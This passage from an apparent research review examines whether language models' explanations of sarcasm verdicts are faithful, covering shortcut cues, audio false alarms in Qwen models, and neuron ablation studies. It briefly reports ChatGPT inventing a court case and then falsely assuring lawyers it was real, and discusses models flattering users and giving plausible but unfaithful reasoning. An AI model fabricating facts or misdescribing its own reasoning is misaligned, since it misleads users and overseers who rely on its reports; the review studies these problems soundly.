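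Mayne and colleagues tested this by replacing each self-explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer. The self-explanations were still more useful for prediction, which the researchers take as evidence that models have some inside knowledge of their own decisions. But the difference was only a few percentage points, and the substitute explanations gave most of the benefit. The results are therefore stronger evidence that explanations carry information about verdicts than that this information comes from inside the model.

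Success at prediction also depends on the choice of altered inputs. Suppose that "best … ever" alone determines a model's verdicts, but its explanations always mention misfortune. If every sarcastic post in the test contains both the phrase and a misfortune, and every sincere one contains neither, the explanations will predict the verdicts well despite being unfaithful. Only a post that contains one without the other, such as the early-flight version, would expose the error. Mayne and colleagues accept that their test is only as good as its altered inputs. They used real records that differed from the original in at most two attributes, so that the changes would be realistic and relevant. Sarcastic posts aren't recorded as tables of attributes, so a similar test for them would need carefully written minimal pairs.

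A good average result is also weak evidence about any single explanation. Depending on the model, about 5% to 15% of the explanations led all five predicting models to the wrong answer.

### The explanation as something to use

In *From Plausible to Actionable*, Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) doubt that self-explanations are faithful, but consider them highly plausible and potentially very useful. They want researchers to study *actionability*, which is how well an explanation helps people make informed decisions and act on them.

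They give three reasons to doubt that self-explanations are faithful. First, they accept Sarkar's argument that models lack access to the process behind their outputs, so the objection about hidden states applies to them too. Second, they argue that a faithful explanation requires the decision to be separate from the explaining, and that asking for an explanation can change the decision. The *Nek Minit* results fit this concern, since Gemma called more texts sarcastic when the prompt told it to analyse them and draft an explanation first. The concern doesn't arise when the user asks for a reason only after the verdict. Third, models tend to agree with users, invent facts and repeat biases, which can all produce a coherent account that has little to do with the real cause.

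Herrewijnen and colleagues then argue that the usual tests of faithfulness don't suit language models, because the three assumptions that Jacovi and Goldberg identified break down:

- **The same predictions imply the same reasoning.** A language model can give different answers and different explanations when it receives the same input twice, so a single run is weak evidence of how it reasons.
- **Similar inputs lead to similar reasoning.** Removing a comma can change a model's answer. If a verdict changes when "late" becomes "early", researchers need to know how often it would also change after an edit that leaves the meaning alone.
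- **Each word contributes independently.** Models sometimes still predict the sentiment of a text after researchers have removed every word that expresses it, apparently by relying on general knowledge. A model may also refuse to judge a text with words missing.

Free-form explanations in ordinary language are especially hard to test. *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024) examined forms of explanation that researchers can check by giving the model an edited text. One such explanation might be that changing a particular word would reverse the model's answer. Faithfulness varied greatly with the model and the dataset. An explanation such as "the writer is feigning delight" doesn't specify an edit, so researchers can't test it this way.

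These problems call for better tests, but they don't show that faithfulness is impossible to measure. Researchers can repeat each question, compare meaningful edits with harmless ones, and use natural minimal pairs instead of deleting words. Mayne and colleagues already meet some of the objections. They used real records, and for two models they ran the questions many times and found that random variation explained less than half of the shortfall from perfect prediction. Herrewijnen and colleagues cite that work but leave prediction tests out of their discussion because, they say, such tests derive from faithfulness and plausibility, so they don't answer the best evidence for the opposing view.

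They propose three uses for language models. A model could put the results of more reliable but technical explanation methods into plain language. It could also give people arguments to weigh before making a decision. Several models could offer competing readings, so that a group considers more possibilities. A customer-service worker who is unsure about the airline post might ask for the best case that it is a complaint and the best case that it is sincere before deciding. This would suit remarks that people interpret differently. Sarkar similarly suggests that a chatbot should state that it can't explain its own behaviour, then offer arguments for and against its answer.

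The main danger is that people believe explanations they shouldn't. Herrewijnen and colleagues themselves cite studies in which people found explanations persuasive even when the model's answer was wrong. Sarkar recalls the New York lawyers who asked ChatGPT whether a court case it had supplied was real. ChatGPT had made the case up, but it replied that the case was real and could be found in legal databases. Barez and colleagues consider the argument that an unfaithful explanation can still be a useful stand-in, but warn that such an explanation can hide biases that only the real computation would reveal.

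Herrewijnen and colleagues largely accept this. They write that "an unfaithful explanation cannot be safely acted upon" and call actionability "a necessary complement to faithfulness, not a substitute for it". They therefore don't go as far as claiming that faithfulness is the wrong standard. Their position is also somewhat at odds with their advice to treat self-explanations as arguments rather than faithful accounts of the model's reasoning.

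These views are easier to reconcile if we consider what the user wants to do. The customer-service worker can check an argument about one post against the post itself, so how the model reached its verdict hardly matters. But the worker needs enough background knowledge to check the argument, and someone who has never heard of Gough Whitlam would lack it in the "nek minit" case. An engineer deciding whether to let the model sort a million posts has to know what its verdicts depend on, and a persuasive but unfaithful explanation could lead to the wrong decision. Herrewijnen and colleagues propose experiments that compare people's decisions with and without explanations, but they report none of their own.

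### The factual questions behind the disagreement

Much of the dispute is about how the model reaches its verdict. If it bases the verdict on a surface cue such as "best … ever", an explanation about feigned delight is unfaithful, even if it describes the post well. If the model works out the writer's attitude and uses that to decide, the same explanation could be broadly true, even though the model wrote it afterwards.

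When a model writes its reasoning before its verdict, the reasoning may produce the verdict or merely accompany it. Barez and colleagues expect that changing a model's stated reasons will often leave its verdict the same. Mayne and colleagues' position depends more on whether explanations predict a model's verdicts on altered posts, including posts where the stated reason is present but other likely causes are absent, or the reverse.

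The remaining question is whether models have *privileged access*, meaning they can report on their own processing better than another model could with the same evidence. If models explain themselves the way Nisbett and Wilson thought people do, an outside model should explain a sarcasm verdict as well as the model that gave it. The outside model should do worse if self-explanations draw on the hidden states behind the verdict.

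## Whether the verdict rests on intent or on surface cues

Models usually explain a sarcasm verdict by citing the speaker's intent. If the verdict came from a surface cue, that explanation misdescribes how the model reached it, even when the speaker did have that intent.

A *shortcut* is a surface pattern that predicts the label in a dataset but isn't what makes a text sarcastic. People also use surface cues, such as overdone praise or a flat voice, to work out intent, so using a cue doesn't by itself mean a model is taking a shortcut. The difference appears when the cue suggests a different label from the intent, as in the early-flight post.

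### Cues that predict the label

Word counts predict sarcasm labels fairly well, even in text that people wrote. Haroon (2026), in *When Benchmarks Mislead*, trained XLM-RoBERTa, a language model much smaller than current chat models, to detect sarcasm in posts from online debates. It reached an F-score of 0.788, while a classifier that used only the frequencies of words and word pairs reached 0.730. On tweets labelled for irony, the language model scored 0.688 and the classifier 0.660. These F-scores average over both labels, so random guessing would score about 0.5. Word counts can't represent who is talking to whom or what has just happened to them. The language model may not have relied on the same words, but it scored only slightly higher than the classifier, so its score is weak evidence that it inferred anyone's intent.

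Other shortcuts are specific to a dataset or a method. *Commander-GPT* (2025) notes that one of the prompting methods it compares tends to treat hashtags as a sign of sarcasm. *Conditional Information Bottleneck for Multimodal Fusion* (2025) examines MUStARD++, a set of sitcom clips labeled with both the emotion a speaker shows and the emotion underneath. The two labels differ in 99% of the sarcastic clips, so a program that receives both can do well by checking whether they match. Programs also do better when the input identifies which character is speaking. Ordinary conversation doesn't come with either kind of label, and the study removed both to make the test fairer.

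### Machine-written sarcasm and human sarcasm

*LLMs in Sarcasm Detection?* (Mahato, Mishra and Ghosh, 2026) makes the strongest claim about shortcuts. Its abstract reports that models are nearly perfect at judging machine-written sarcasm but do no better than chance on human speech. It concludes that the models exploit statistical patterns typical of generated text and remain "semantically blind" to the cues that irony depends on. The evidence comes from the geometry of hidden states, entropy analysis, and causal interventions.

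*Entropy* measures how uncertain the next word is. If a language model gives the possible next words the probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on, the entropy in bits is

*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ.

A choice between two equally likely words has an entropy of 1 bit. If one word has a probability of 90% and the other 10%, the entropy falls to 0.47 bits. Text generators tend to choose likely words, so their writing is often more predictable than human writing. Mahato and colleagues describe this low entropy as the signature that the models use.

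If a machine wrote both the sarcastic and the sincere texts, however, low entropy can help distinguish them only if one kind is more predictable than the other. The generator might, for example, write sarcasm in a few stock forms, such as "Oh great, another …", and vary its sincere texts more. A model that recognises those forms has at least learned something about how sarcasm sounds. If people wrote only the sincere texts, a model could score well by detecting machine writing, without learning anything about sarcasm.

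The kinds of evidence also support different conclusions. Hidden states can show that a model separates sarcastic from sincere texts only when a machine wrote them, but that wouldn't reveal which property separates them. An entropy analysis can show that predictability correlates with the verdicts, and an intervention can test whether the verdicts depend on it. But a model could use predictability on machine-written text and still use some grasp of intent on other text. To show that a model is insensitive to intent, researchers would also have to change the speaker's intent in human-written texts and find that the verdicts stayed the same.

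*When AI Rewrites, Classifiers Relax* (2026) found that sentiment classifiers, which judge whether a text expresses a favourable or unfavourable opinion, became more accurate when AI paraphrases replaced human-written social media text. Since the paraphrases were meant to preserve the meaning, the change in wording apparently made the task easier. This fits the idea that machine-written tests overstate a model's ability, but it doesn't prove that the classifiers used a shortcut, because a paraphrase may also state the writer's attitude more plainly.

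Other results on human material are mixed. The models in the meme study by Zhou and colleagues did about as well as a program that calls every meme sarcastic, but Gemini-3.5-Flash understood nearly all the irony in the television comedy in *PILAPS*. Gemini may have seen the scripts in training, so its score probably overstates how well it would do on an unfamiliar conversation. Even so, the score is hard to reconcile with the view that language models in general can only guess when the irony comes from people.

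### Other explanations for the gap

Models could also do worse on human sarcasm because the labels are unreliable. Suppose that half the texts in a test are sarcastic, that a model judges a proportion *a* of them correctly, and that a proportion *q* of the labels are wrong at random. The model's measured accuracy is then

*a*(1 − *q*) + (1 − *a*)*q*.

If a fifth of the labels were wrong, a model that is right 98% of the time would still score about 79%. Its score would fall to 50% only if half the labels were wrong, which would make them useless. Random labelling errors are therefore unlikely to explain a fall from near-perfect accuracy to chance level.

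Errors in sarcasm labels follow patterns, though. In *The Difficult Case of Intended and Perceived Sarcasm*, Jang and Frassinelli (2025) studied 7,036 responses from the Conversational Sarcasm Corpus. For each response, the speaker and four to six outside observers had rated the sarcasm and the speaker's annoyance. One speaker, asked by a friend about plans for a date, answered, "We're going for Malaysian and then a gig." The speaker gave this the highest sarcasm rating, and an observer gave it the lowest. Another speaker answered a friend's remarks about Japanese food with "That's cool to hear!" and reported no sarcasm or annoyance, but an observer gave the highest rating for both.

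Observers' ratings of sarcasm differed more from the speaker's when the speaker's annoyance didn't match the sarcasm, for instance when someone was sarcastic without being annoyed. Models also did worse on these responses. Against the speakers' own labels, Llama-3.1-8B's F-score fell from 0.70 when annoyance and sarcasm matched to 0.56 when they didn't, and Qwen2.5-7B's fell from 0.59 to 0.36. One of the larger models also did worse when observers agreed less with each other, scoring 0.53 against their labels, compared with 0.71 when they mostly agreed.

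Some of the models' errors on human sarcasm therefore come from remarks whose meaning people can't recover either. But the models were also far from perfect on the clearer remarks, so ambiguity doesn't explain all of their errors. The models were fairly small, with three to eight billion parameters, and larger ones may do better. The best check on a result like that of Mahato and colleagues is to have people judge the same human texts, because *iSarcasm* showed that outside readers often misjudge what writers intended. If people also did little better than guessing, the models' failure would be due more to the texts than to the models.

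Another possible cause is missing context, since a remark taken out of a conversation may not give anyone enough information to judge it. Jang and Frassinelli included the situation in every prompt, and the scores above are still modest. They then also told the models how annoyed the speaker had been, which a real observer would have to guess. The F-score of Qwen2.5-3B against speakers' labels rose by 0.12 where annoyance and sarcasm matched and by 0.14 where they didn't. Llama-3.1-8B gained 0.02 on the first group and lost 0.07 on the second. For most of these models, the difficulty wasn't simply that they didn't know how annoyed the speaker was. Jang and Frassinelli didn't test the models without the situation, so their results don't show how much it helped.

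Jang and Frassinelli also asked two of the smaller models to judge the remarks as an outside observer would. The models still wrote at length about the speaker's emotions and message, and their scores did not improve. They take this as a sign that such models adopt the speaker's perspective by default. As further evidence, the models agreed with the speakers' labels more than with the observers' when annoyance and sarcasm matched. But what a model writes about a speaker's feelings can't by itself show that those feelings decided the verdict.

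A change of genre could also explain part of the gap, since machine-written examples and human conversation differ in length, subject and style. Haroon's results give a rough idea of the size of this effect when people wrote all the texts. The model trained on debate posts scored 0.788 on posts of the same kind and 0.642 on tweets, which is still clearly above guessing. The same kind of model trained on tweets scored 0.688 on them, so about two thirds of the drop came from the tweets being harder and about a third from the change of genre.

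Genre and shortcuts partly overlap as explanations, since a cue that works in debates may be missing from tweets. Researchers could tell the possibilities apart by collecting sarcastic and sincere texts from both people and a machine, on the same subjects and at similar lengths. A model that judged intent would separate sarcastic from sincere texts in both groups, whereas one that relied on signs of machine writing would sort them by who wrote them. Human readers could identify texts whose intent can't be judged from the words and context provided.

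### False alarms in spoken sarcasm

Speech allows a more direct test, because researchers can change how a sentence sounds without changing its words. In *When Models Hear What They Expect*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen2.5-Omni and Qwen3-Omni, two open models that accept text and sound. They used 1,202 English clips from the sitcoms in MUStARD++ and 2,705 Mandarin clips from televised stand-up comedy. About half the clips in each collection were sarcastic. Before testing, they reduced background noise and audience laughter in the recordings, which could have revealed the answer.

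The models judged the clips under five conditions:

- the transcript alone
- the speech alone
- filtered speech alone
- the transcript with the speech
- the transcript with filtered speech

The filter removed sound above 300 hertz, which left the *prosody* (the melody, rhythm and loudness of the voice) but made the words almost unrecognisable. A speech recogniser got 9% of the characters wrong on the full English recordings and 91% wrong on the filtered ones.

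Qwen3-Omni almost never answered "sarcastic" when given only filtered speech. When it had a transcript, adding sound made it give that answer much more often. Adding full speech to the transcript led it to wrongly call another 9.8% of all English clips and 8.6% of all Mandarin clips sarcastic. About half the clips were sincere, so the English increase amounts to roughly a fifth of the sincere clips.

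Qwen3-Omni missed less sarcasm when it had audio, although according to the study's abstract, audio raised false alarms without improving the detection of real sarcasm. The share of all clips in which it missed sarcasm fell by 7.5 percentage points in English and 9.7 in Mandarin. It also produced more false alarms, so its accuracy dropped by about two percentage points in English and rose by only about one in Mandarin. Qwen2.5-Omni also produced more false alarms in Mandarin, but adding full speech hardly changed the number in English.

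Chen and colleagues report that the transcript with full speech gave the best or joint-best average F-scores. That average weights three parts of each collection equally, although one part is much larger than the others. In the largest part of the English collection, which holds 841 of the 1,202 clips, both models did better with the transcript alone.

To find out what caused the false alarms, the researchers measured 66 acoustic features. In the English clips, sarcastic lines had a higher peak loudness than sincere ones and a median pitch 0.40 standard deviations lower. Sarcastic Mandarin lines had more total pause time and more rises and falls in pitch. The researchers then looked at sincere clips that the models judged correctly from the transcript but called sarcastic when they also received either kind of sound. These clips had higher pitch and more frequent or irregular pauses than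 the sincere clips the models judged correctly. In English, the models were therefore responding to high pitch, although the sarcastic clips tended to have lower pitch.

Chen and colleagues conclude that the models rely on a stereotype of expressive speech. The acoustic comparison alone is weak evidence for this in English, where only four of the 66 features differed significantly and about three would do so by chance at the usual 5% threshold. The models' hidden states are a further clue, because the part of the model that converts sound into hidden states placed the false alarms roughly midway between real sarcasm and correctly judged sincere speech. By the acoustic measurements, the false alarms were more than twice as far from the sarcasm as from the sincere speech. Some of the confusion therefore arises before the model has combined the voice with the transcript.

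### Changing only pitch and pauses

The researchers next took sincere clips that the models had judged correctly, raised the pitch by 8.8%, and lengthened some of the pauses. In the English clips, they made existing pauses about 50% longer. The words and the sincere label stayed the same. The models now called 34% to 61% of the English clips sarcastic, and 19% to 41% of the Mandarin ones. The highest rate came from Qwen3-Omni when it received the English transcript with filtered speech. When the researchers made the opposite changes to sincere clips that the models had wrongly called sarcastic, the models corrected 30% to 56% of their verdicts.

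These results are evidence that prosody affects the verdicts, but the rates probably overstate its effect. The researchers chose clips that the models had already judged correctly, so the false-alarm rate started at zero. If a model's answers vary from run to run, it would get some of those clips wrong the second time even if they were unaltered. The test in the opposite direction has the same problem, because it starts with clips the models got wrong. Chen and colleagues don't report rerunning the models on unaltered clips, which would show how many verdicts change anyway. This variation is unlikely to explain most of a 61% rate, but it could explain a larger share of the lower rates.

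The study also does not separate the effects of pitch and pauses, because the researchers changed both together. The editing slightly reduced the measured sound quality too. Lowering the pitch by the same amount would help show whether the models respond to high pitch or to signs of editing.

Adding speech to the transcript also raised false alarms in Google DeepMind's Gemini 3 Flash Preview, by 13.2 percentage points in English and 4.6 in Mandarin. This is good evidence that the problem isn't limited to the Qwen models. But the same changes to pitch and pauses reversed only 5% to 17% of Gemini's correct verdicts. The lower end of that range is hard to interpret without a second run on unaltered clips. When the researchers designed new changes based on Gemini's own false alarms, the rate for English speech alone rose by another 21 points, so Gemini seems to rely partly on different cues.

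Gemini's results also complicate Chen and colleagues' argument that the false alarms come from a perceived clash between the transcript and the voice, so that neither input would cause them alone. In English, Gemini produced more false alarms from speech alone than from the transcript alone. A clash with the transcript may add to the errors, but it doesn't seem necessary for them. Gemini could still have compared the voice with the words it recognised in the speech.

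People might also hear the altered clips as sarcastic. If so, the models would be responding to a misleading voice much as a person would, and "shortcut" would describe this less well. Chen and colleagues cite earlier work in which English listeners rated speech as more sarcastic when it lasted longer and had modified pitch, but they don't report testing their own clips on listeners.

A separate experiment suggests that at least Qwen3-Omni responds to voices differently from people. For *What Makes Synthetic Speech Sound Sarcastic?*, Li, Nayak and Coler (2026) generated 24 neutral English sentences in eight styles that varied in loudness, speed and pitch movement, then asked 66 listeners and Qwen3-Omni to rate how sarcastic the recordings sounded. Listeners rated loud speech as more sarcastic, while speed made little difference to them. Qwen3-Omni rated slow speech as more sarcastic and hardly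 responded to loudness. Across the recordings, the two sets of ratings were not significantly correlated (−0.11, on a scale where 1 means the same ranking).

Listeners agreed only weakly with one another, and many were not native English speakers. Li and colleagues also didn't vary average pitch or pauses separately, so their results don't show how people would judge the altered clips. Still, the results show that a model can use prosody to judge sarcasm but weigh it differently than people do.

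### Reasoning that cites a clash between words and tone

Qwen3-Omni writes a chain of thought before its verdict, and Chen and colleagues print examples for two clips. In the first, a character says "You had no relationship!!", which the dataset labels as sincere. The model's reasoning describes a "high-pitched, drawn-out tone" and a "clear contradiction between words and tone" with the transcript and full speech, and "playful exaggeration" with filtered speech. Both times, it treats the words as serious and the voice as playful, and concludes from the mismatch that the line is sarcastic.

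This reasoning sounds plausible, because a clash between words and tone is a common sign of sarcasm. If the dataset's label is right, though, the speaker was not being sarcastic. The reasoning may still identify part of what produced the verdict, since it mentions high pitch, and raised pitch is one of the two changes that caused false alarms in the experiment. A model can therefore name a cue that influenced its verdict and still misjudge what the speaker meant. Such reasoning would mislead someone trying to understand the scene, but it could show an engineer that the model gives too much weight to high pitch.

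The evidence that pitch mattered for this clip is indirect, though. It comes from changes to groups of other clips, and the study doesn't report whether lowering the pitch of "You had no relationship!!" would change the verdict. The quoted phrases also don't clearly mention pauses, the other cue the researchers changed, so even if pitch did influence the verdict, the reasoning may have left out something equally important.

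The second example, a Mandarin clip whose pitch the researchers had raised, shows that high pitch isn't always enough to produce a false alarm. Given the transcript and full speech, the model describes the voice in its reasoning as "light, cheerful, amused" and correctly answers that the line is not sarcastic. Given filtered speech, it describes the same delivery as "strained, high-pitched", with mocking, forced laughter, and answers that the line is sarcastic.

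Chen and colleagues suggest that full speech gives the model a context in which the raised pitch seems normal. If so, the verdict depends on how the model interprets the pitch, and the reasoning reports that interpretation. But the model might already have been leaning towards a verdict and described the voice to match. Both explanations fit the two examples, which the researchers chose as illustrations.

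A larger test could at least check whether the reasoning mentions the right cue. Researchers could collect many false alarms with similarly high pitch, lower the pitch in all of them by the same amount, and see how often the verdict changes. If the reasoning is faithful on this point, the verdict should change more often in clips where the reasoning mentioned pitch than in clips where it didn't. If it changes equally often in both, a mention of pitch reveals little about why the model reached its verdict.

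## Where pragmatic judgements are computed in the network

An explanation such as "the writer is feigning delight" is a claim about the writer's mind. It can describe how a model reached its answer only if the model represents what the writer thinks or wants and that representation affects the answer.

In people, the brain regions that respond to stories about other people's beliefs also help with understanding sarcasm, as AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025) note in *The LLM Language Network*. If language models are similar, pragmatic judgement and theory of mind should use some of the same parts of the network. In *On Emergent Social World Models*, Polina Tsvilodub and four co-authors call this idea *functional integration* and test it by comparing models' scores and by switching off parts of their networks.

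### Scores on the two kinds of task

The researchers tested 48 open models, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, on 16 sets of questions about pragmatics and 22 about theory of mind. The pragmatic questions covered ten phenomena, including irony, metaphor and indirect speech. Models that did well on one kind of question tended to do well on the other, with a correlation of 0.68.

Larger models tend to be better at both, so this correlation alone is weak evidence of shared machinery. The researchers therefore tested two further predictions with statistical controls. One was that a model's family, size and training should predict its accuracy equally well whether a dataset tests pragmatics or theory of mind. The estimated difference between the two kinds of dataset was close to zero (−0.03), but its 95% interval ran from −0.74 to 0.67. If these figures are in log-odds, the usual scale for this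 kind of regression, the interval includes large differences in either direction.

The other prediction was that a model's theory-of-mind score would predict its pragmatic score better than its general language ability does. The researchers measured language ability with a grammar test and a test of judging whether one sentence follows from another. The theory-of-mind score was clearly the better predictor, so basic language skill probably doesn't explain the correlation. General reasoning ability still could, because the comparison didn't measure it. The comparison also left out model family because the regression failed to run properly with it.

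### Finding units and switching them off

To look inside the models, the researchers used *functional localisation*, a method from neuroscience. Neuroscientists record brain activity while people read two sets of stories, only one of which requires a particular ability, and look for regions that respond differently to the two sets. In a language model, the equivalent of a small brain region is a *unit*, one of the numbers in a layer's hidden state. Llama-3-8B has 32 layers with 4,096 units each, or 131,072 units in total.

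In one of the target stories, Tom leaves his keys in a bowl, and Mia moves them to a drawer while he is out. The model has to say where Tom will look for them first. In a control story, a bus now leaves an hour later than the printed schedule shows, and the model has to say what the schedule shows. Both stories involve outdated information, but only Tom's requires the model to attribute a false belief to a person.

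GPT-5 wrote 1,400 such items, modelled on materials from brain-imaging studies. They form four collections, called *localisers*, which cover beliefs and desires, irony and deceit, games played for money, and harmful intent. The researchers ran the items through 20 open models from the Llama, Qwen, Falcon and Gemma families and recorded every unit's value at the last token before the answer. They then compared each unit's values for target and control stories using Welch's *t*-test:

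*t* = (*m*₁ − *m*₂) / √(*s*₁²/*n*₁ + *s*₂²/*n*₂).

Here *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the unit's average values for the target and control stories, *s*₁ and *s*₂ are the standard deviations, and *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers of stories. Suppose a unit averages 0.8 on target stories and 0.5 on control stories, with a standard deviation of 0.6 on both. With 100 stories of each kind, *t* is about 3.5, which would rarely happen by chance. With ten of each, *t* is about 1.1, which would often happen by chance. A network has so many units that thousands would pass a 5% test by luck, so the researchers corrected for the number of tests.

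The researchers selected the units with the largest differences, up to 1% of the network, and *ablated* them by setting them to zero. Each model then answered questions from 19 to 24 datasets on which it had done better than chance. For comparison, they also ablated an equal number of units that hardly distinguished target from control stories. Most studies use random units for this comparison. Adding them here would have been useful, because units that don't respond to the contrast may also be unusual in other ways.

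### How much the ablation mattered

Across all models and localisers, ablating the theory-of-mind units lowered performance by an average of 0.30 on pragmatic tasks (95% interval 0.20 to 0.39) and 0.25 on theory-of-mind tasks (0.14 to 0.35). If these figures are in log-odds, a model that answered 70% of the pragmatic questions correctly before ablation would fall to about 63%.

Ablating the comparison units caused most of the same loss. Ablating the theory-of-mind units caused an extra loss of only 0.07 on pragmatic tasks (0.02 to 0.12) and 0.06 on theory-of-mind tasks (0.02 to 0.11). The same model would fall to about 65% without the comparison units, so the choice of units accounts for less than two percentage points of the drop.

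The average hides large differences between localisers. For each one, the table shows the loss on pragmatic tasks and how much it exceeded the loss from ablating the comparison units.

| Stories used to find the units | Loss on pragmatic tasks | Extra loss over comparison units (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Games played for money | 0.58 | 0.50 (0.39 to 0.63) |
| Beliefs and desires | 0.39 | 0.22 (0.09 to 0.34) |
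| All four collections | 0.29 | 0.05 (−0.07 to 0.17) |
| Irony and deceit | 0.23 | −0.05 (−0.18 to 0.07) |
| Harmful intent | 0.16 | −0.08 (−0.20 to 0.05) |

The games produced by far the strongest result. The irony and deceit stories, which seem closest to sarcasm, produced no extra loss. Under a stricter rule, which required a unit to distinguish every kind of target story from every kind of control story, the irony and deceit units mattered less than the comparison units (−0.13, interval −0.26 to −0.01). The researchers call this localiser's failure puzzling.

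The question format may be part of the reason. In one of the ironic stories, Luca and Giulia are stuck in traffic on the way to a wedding, and Luca sighs, "Great, we'll be early". The model then chooses between "literal", "deceitful", "ironic" and "meaningless". Every story has the same four options, and the correct answers for the target stories always differ from those for the control stories. A unit that only helps the model output the word "ironic" would therefore pass the test. The strongest units for this localiser were concentrated in the last layers, as expected if many of them help to choose the answer word. Such units might not contribute to understanding irony in other tasks.

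The ablation results also don't include a separate figure for irony or sarcasm. Most models answered questions about ironic stories and a set of questions about understanding sarcasm, but the researchers averaged these scores with those from the other pragmatic tasks. They didn't test any of the 20 models after ablation on SarcV2, a collection of sarcastic and sincere social media posts. For each model, they kept only the datasets on which it did better than chance, so the models were probably poor at judging these posts even before ablation.

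The researchers call their evidence "suggestive", which seems right. The extra loss came mainly from the game and belief localisers, and they acknowledge that their conclusions depend on whether the datasets measure what they are supposed to. They also describe ablation as a coarse method that reveals little about what individual units do.

### What else the units could be doing

Units that both kinds of task depend on might support reading in general, so the researchers also tested the effect of ablation on the two general language tests. The estimated loss was 0.13, with an interval from −0.10 to 0.35, which includes both no loss and a loss as large as the one on pragmatic tasks. The estimated difference between the two losses was 0.17, with an interval from −0.07 to 0.41. This interval also includes zero, so the study doesn't establish that the units matter more for pragmatics than for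 language in general.

The game stories control better for reading because the same story appears with two different questions. In one story, Nora means to offer Ben half of 20 euros, but a glitch changes her offer to 1 euro and Ben rejects it. The target question is what Ben believes about the offer, and the control question is how much money he will have. The story can't explain why a unit responds differently to the two questions. The answer options might, because one answer to the belief question is "Nora is trying to cheat him", while one answer to the money question is "1 Euro". Some of the units could be responding to questions about amounts.

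Ablation might also damage a model's ability to answer multiple-choice questions. The grammar test wouldn't reveal this, because it only compares the probabilities a model assigns to a grammatical sentence and an ungrammatical one. The researchers also tested 13 of the models on multiple-choice analogies. Ablating the units found with the game stories reduced performance on analogies less than on pragmatic tasks, so the question format is unlikely to explain the whole effect.

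The most serious alternative is that the shared units help the model keep track of which facts belong to which person or object. This possibility comes from another of their additional tests, *entity tracking*, in which the model reads what several boxes contain and completes a statement about one of them. For most localisers, including those based on games and beliefs, ablation reduced performance on this task more than on either pragmatics or theory of mind. Judging sarcasm also requires this tracking, since the model has to connect the delay to the airline being praised. But a model can make that connection without representing the passenger's annoyance.

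### Other searches for theory-of-mind units

Earlier results were mixed. AlKhamissi and colleagues introduced this form of localisation for language models, and it worked well for language itself. They found units that distinguished sentences from strings of made-up words and ablated the top 1%. The models normally completed "The quick brown fox" with "jumps over the lazy dog", but after the ablation Mistral-7B produced "foxfool foolfoolfoolfool". Ablating the same number of randomly chosen units left the completion intact.

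The same method found specialised theory-of-mind units in only four of ten models. In the other six, ablating the units it selected did not harm performance significantly more than ablating random ones. Tsvilodub and colleagues suggest that the earlier study used too few stories, which is plausible because *t* depends strongly on the number of stories.

Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025) found a clearer negative result in *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*. They used ten stories about false beliefs and ten about outdated photographs to find theory-of-mind units in 11 language models. On three tests of false belief, ablating these units did not hurt performance significantly more than ablating random units or the least active ones. Ablating units that responded to difficult arithmetic caused a larger average drop in performance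 than ablating the theory-of-mind units on all three tests.

Research on grammar shows what a successful result can look like. In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2026) used 500 pairs of sentences to find units for each of 67 grammatical patterns, then tested the models on new pairs. Ablating the units reduced accuracy by 7.6 percentage points on average, compared with 1.7 for random units. To check that the localisation wasn't arbitrary, they compared the units found from two halves of the data for each pattern, which overlapped by 63% to 95%. When they assigned the labels "grammatical" and "ungrammatical" at random, the overlap fell to about 1%, roughly chance level. A similar test with shuffled labels would be useful for theory of mind. Even for grammar, the average drop in accuracy ranged from 0.8 points in one model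 to 20.9 in another, so differences between models aren't unique to social reasoning.

The best evidence for separate machinery for social reasoning comes from minimal pairs, which are prompts that differ in one small detail. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) tested six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters on 46 tasks involving language and formal, physical and social reasoning. In one pair, Ali either wins or loses a competition, and the model has to say whether he feels joyful or sad. For each neuron inside a layer, the researchers estimated how much the answer would change if the neuron took its value from the other version of the prompt. They then selected the most influential 0.1% of neurons for each task.

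Tasks of the same kind shared 12.9% of these neurons on average, compared with 3.0% for tasks of different kinds. Replacing the values of neurons selected for one social task lowered accuracy by 7.9 percentage points on other social tasks and by 2.0 points on non-social tasks. The effect was specific but weaker than in the other three areas. Shared vocabulary is unlikely to explain all of the overlap between tasks, because the older and much weaker GPT-2 separated language from reasoning but did not separate the three kinds of reasoning. Further checks also showed that similar wording did not fully account for the overlap.

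Four of the six models also appear in Jamaa and colleagues' study, so the method probably explains much of the difference between the results. Changing one fact and measuring its effect on the answer finds relevant neurons more precisely than comparing average activity for two groups of stories. But Han and colleagues did not include irony or any other pragmatic task, so their study doesn't show whether pragmatic judgements use the social-reasoning neurons. The two airline posts have the same structure as the pair about Ali. If changing "late" to "early" affected the verdict through those neurons, that would be much better evidence for an explanation that mentions the passenger's attitude.

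### Literal and figurative readings of idioms

Studies of idioms show in more detail how a network moves beyond the literal meaning of words. In *Tug-of-war between idioms' figurative and literal interpretations in LLMs*, Oh, Huang and colleagues (2025) gave models unfinished sentences such as "He would kick the bucket because he was so". Continuing with "old" or "sick" suggests that the model has read the idiom as "die", while "angry" suggests an actual kick. For each of 245 idioms, they compiled 20 words that fit the figurative reading and 20 that fit the literal one, and measured the total probability of each set. Most of the detailed results come from Llama-3.2-1B, a small model, but the main patterns also appeared in three other models with up to eight billion parameters.

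The figurative meaning emerged very early. Oh and colleagues replaced the output of individual components at the idiom's words with an average over all the idioms. This had a large effect in the first four layers and almost none afterwards. Disabling attention in the second layer, for example, lowered the probability of the figurative words by 0.30 and raised that of the literal words by 0.16. (*Attention* is the part of a layer that brings in information from other positions.)

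They also copied the activity of the important components from the idiom sentence into a literal paraphrase, "He would kick the container because he was so". This raised the probability of the figurative words by 0.17 and lowered the probability of the literal words by 0.29, while copying the activity of random components changed both by less than 0.01. But the effect varied greatly between idioms.

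From about the fifth layer, the hidden state at "because", the word after the idiom, was closer to the figurative paraphrase than to the literal one. Information passing through that position mainly favoured the figurative reading, while information passing directly from the idiom to the end of the sentence mainly favoured the literal one. Both readings therefore remained available when the model chose its next word.

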